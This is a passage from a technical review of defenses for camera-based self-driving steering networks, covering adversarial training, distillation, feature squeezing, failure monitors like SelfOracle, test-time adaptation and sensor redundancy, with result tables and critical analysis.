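Unlike weather, an attacker can adapt to a defense. Deng and colleagues tested four defenses on recorded images, against the same five attacks they had used on undefended networks. For the first defense, adversarial training, they added images from one attack to the training data and retrained each network. The table shows the results for their version of DAVE-2. As before, an attack succeeds if it changes the output by more than 0.3.

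| Attack images added | RMSE without attack | IT-FGSM | Opt | Opt_uni | AdvGAN | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| IT-FGSM | 0.112 | 12.0% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Opt | 0.112 | 16.0% | 90.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Opt_uni | 0.114 | 11.2% | 92.1% | 100% | 99.7% | 94.0% |
| AdvGAN | 0.112 | 15.0% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.5% |
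| AdvGAN_uni | 0.116 | 13.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 89.5% |

Retraining helped against IT-FGSM, the weakest attack, and hardly at all against the others. The error on ordinary images rose by 6 to 10 percent, although VGG16's error fell in four of five cases. Opt_uni succeeded on at least 99.9 percent of images for all three networks, even after training on its own perturbations. The likely reason is that the team generated the training images in advance. Retraining changes the weights, and the attacker can then compute a new perturbation for the new weights. A stronger form of adversarial training recomputes the perturbations throughout training and minimizes

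$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon}\bigl(f(x+\eta)-y\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Finding the inner maximum with five gradient steps makes training about six times as expensive.

Training against computed noise may also help with natural changes. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested an adversarially trained planner with six corruptions, including snow, frost and changed contrast. It reports that the distance between planned and recorded paths fell by an average of 0.15, presumably in meters.

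Deng and colleagues' second defense was distillation, which trains a new network to match the original's outputs and the values in its last hidden layer. This smooths the network's gradients. On Epoch, the best setting reduced IT-FGSM's success rate from about 60 to 10 percent. Distillation also helped against Opt, but not against the universal and generative attacks.

The third defense monitors the car's hardware for the extra computing load of an attack running on it. IT-FGSM and Opt raised graphics processor use by 17 to 36 percentage points and delayed each prediction by 42 to 244 milliseconds. The two universal attacks added only 1 percentage point and caused no measurable delay, so this defense misses the attacks that are fast enough to use in a moving car.

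The fourth, feature squeezing, simplifies each image and checks whether the steering output changes. One version reduces each color channel from 256 levels to 16, and another replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighborhood. Both remove much of a faint pattern but leave the road visible, so a large change in the output suggests an attack. With an alarm threshold of 0.01, the check caught nearly all attacks but raised a false alarm on about 40 percent of ordinary images. With a threshold of 0.05, it caught 78 percent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary images, or one every second at 20 frames per second. The check also reruns the steering network on each simplified image.

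These results do not show how well the defenses would work against an attacker who knows about them. The attacker could search for a perturbation that changes the output equally for the original and simplified images, so that feature squeezing detects no difference. Deng and colleagues mentioned an attack that bypasses feature squeezing but did not test it because it takes 20 to 30 seconds for one small image of a digit. That delay matters less for a universal perturbation, which the attacker can compute in advance.

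The evidence for distillation has a similar gap, because Deng and colleagues left out the attack that Carlini and Wagner had already used to defeat it on image classifiers. A defense that stops five known attacks may fail against a sixth, so convincing evidence requires either tests with attacks designed for that defense or a formal proof.

### Changing the architecture

*Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (Nadella, Barua and colleagues, 2022) changed the network instead of its training data, by adding attention modules. Each module computes a mask the same size as the feature maps and multiplies the two, strengthening some regions of the image and weakening others. The researchers tested one network on recorded images and another on images from Udacity's simulator, each with and without attention. They attacked the networks with the fast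 gradient-sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and trims the perturbation back to its size limit after each.

The paper reports that attention improved robustness by up to 56 percent, but the gain depends strongly on the test.

| Network and images | Attack and size limit | MSE without attention | MSE with attention | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
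| ResNet32, recorded | FGSM, 0.01 | 0.214 | 0.200 | 6.5% |
| ResNet32, recorded | FGSM, 3 | 0.336 | 0.291 | 13.4% |
| ResNet32, recorded | PGD, 0.01 | 4.763 | 2.581 | 45.8% |
| ResNet32, recorded | PGD, 3 | 5.853 | 2.695 | 54.0% |
| ResNet26, simulated | FGSM, 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.183 | 27.7% |
| ResNet26, simulated | FGSM, 0.7 | 0.574 | 0.252 | 56.1% |
| ResNet26, simulated | PGD, 0.5 | 9.464 | 5.558 | 41.3% |
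| ResNet26, simulated | PGD, 0.7 | 9.636 | 5.616 | 41.7% |

Because these are squared errors, a 56 percent reduction means the typical steering error fell by about a third. The networks with attention still failed badly under PGD. Without an attack, ResNet32 had an MSE of 0.053 on the recorded images, which corresponds to a typical error of 13 degrees. The best PGD result in the table, 2.581, corresponds to 92 degrees. A car with either version would leave the road if errors of that size persisted.

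Raising the limit on perturbation size 300-fold, from 0.01 to 3, increased the error of ResNet32 with attention by only 4 percent under PGD. A much higher limit should allow far larger changes to the image, so perhaps the attack's search stopped early or the limit didn't work as intended. A stronger search might reduce or eliminate the reported advantage.

### Monitoring while driving

A monitor leaves the steering network unchanged and raises an alarm when its output may be unreliable. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced SelfOracle, which measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The autoencoder trains only on normal driving, so it should reconstruct familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones poorly.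 The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The software sets the alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In the paper's example for DAVE-2, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038, and allowing false alarms on 1 percent of normal images gives a threshold of about 0.065. The software averages the error over several frames so that a single odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

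Stocco, Weiss and colleagues had DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur drive in Udacity's simulator through intermittent rain, snow, fog and darkness. They then ran the monitor, SelfOracle, on the recorded images. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came at least about four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle predicted 77 percent of these failures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal conditions.

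With one of the best autoencoders and a loose threshold, the monitor predicted 149 of DAVE-2's 196 failures, or 76 percent. It also raised false alarms in 4.2 percent of normal three-second windows, or roughly one every 70 seconds. A stricter threshold reduced that to 0.3 percent, or one every 17 minutes, but the monitor then predicted only 55 percent of failures. With either threshold, no failure followed about two thirds of the alarms in the changed conditions. Unusual images that the network could handle probably triggered many of these alarms.

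*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, that it has no information about what happens inside the steering network. Their only connection is that they were trained on the same images. This matters most for computed perturbations. Changing every pixel by 2 brightness steps out of 255 adds only about 0.00006 to the reconstruction error if the pattern is unrelated to the existing errors. The monitor would almost certainly miss this change, even if it altered the steering by many degrees.

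Later monitors examine the steering network itself. ThirdEye computes its alarm score from maps of the image regions the network is using. Uncertainty quantification compares several predictions for the same image, for example from separately trained networks, and treats a wide spread as a warning. Networks with the same gaps in their training data may still give the same wrong answer. Other monitors, such as MarMot, apply metamorphic relations during the drive by comparing the network's outputs for an image and an altered copy.

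An alarm is useful only if the car has time to respond safely. The car can ask a person to take over, slow down, stop, or switch to another driving system. The simulated cars in the SelfOracle study had a top speed of 30 mph (13.4 meters per second), at which a car covers 54 meters in four seconds. Braking moderately, at 3 meters per second squared, would stop it in 30 meters, but something still has to steer. If the only steering network is the one that caused the alarm, stopping in a bend may be dangerous. The study did not test any of these responses, so it does not show how many crashes the alarms would have prevented.

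### Adapting the network on the road

Software can adjust the network to new conditions during the drive instead of raising an alarm. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer planners in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. Their software changes only the scales and offsets in some of the planner's normalization layers. The paper reports that these are 0.11 percent of the parameters on average, but its own counts give about 0.01 percent.

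Correct labels are not available while the car is driving, so the software adjusts the planner to make its detections more certain and to bring its earlier prediction of the car's current position closer to the actual position. It rejects any adjustment that does not improve that prediction, and it keeps the parameters close to their recent average to prevent drift.

The table shows the average distance between planned and recorded paths on nuScenes recordings with severe image noise. "Recovered" is the share of the noise-induced increase in distance that adaptation removed.

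| Planner | Clean images | With noise | After adaptation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 5.29 m | 4.60 m | 34.3% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.38 m | 1.25 m | 29.5% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.80 m | 0.76 m | 18.2% |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 m | 1.50 m | 1.40 m | 26.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.77 m | 0.74 m | 15.0% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.65 m | 0.63 m | 94.8% |

With noise, mean recovery was 36.4 percent across the six planners, but 24.7 percent without CoIRL-AD. CoIRL-AD recovered nearly all of its added error, which means little because noise had added only two centimeters. Mean recovery was 57.6 percent in fog and 22 to 26 percent with snow, changed brightness, or a mix of motion blur and position errors. Adaptation took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame on a data-center processor, so it would probably take longer on a car's computer.

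A test on recordings also favors this method, because the software compares the planner's prediction with where a competent human driver went. When the planner drives, the car goes roughly where the planner sends it, so the prediction and the position may agree even if the car is heading off the road, and the comparison then offers little correction. Fang and colleagues describe a closed-loop drive in a simulator in which UniAD collided with another car without adaptation and finished the route with adaptation, but a single case is not enough to establish that the method works when the planner drives.

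A smaller distance error does not guarantee fewer collisions. When the software adjusted UniAD using only the position match, it reversed 20 percent of the increase in distance error caused by the image changes, but the collision rate was slightly higher than without adaptation. Using both signals reduced the collision rate from 0.95 to 0.72 percent, still well above the 0.29 percent on clean images.

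### Other sensors and maps

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA recommended combining a system like PilotNet with additional sensors and maps, and noted that production systems include diverse and redundant parts for safety.

The benefit of adding a second system to a camera network depends on whether the two fail at different times. Suppose each fails in 1 percent of situations. If their failures are independent, they fail together in 0.01 percent of situations. But if half of each system's failures happen in the same dense fog, they fail together in at least 0.5 percent, which is at least 50 times as often.

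Laser scanners and cameras can both fail in strong sunlight. In the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the laser-based system collided with obstacles at the two higher strengths of simulated sunlight, and the original camera network failed on all three drives in real low sun. When two systems disagree, the car needs a way to decide which to follow. A map can help because it shows the course of the road in any weather, but the car has to know its position accurately to use it, and roadworks can make the map wrong.
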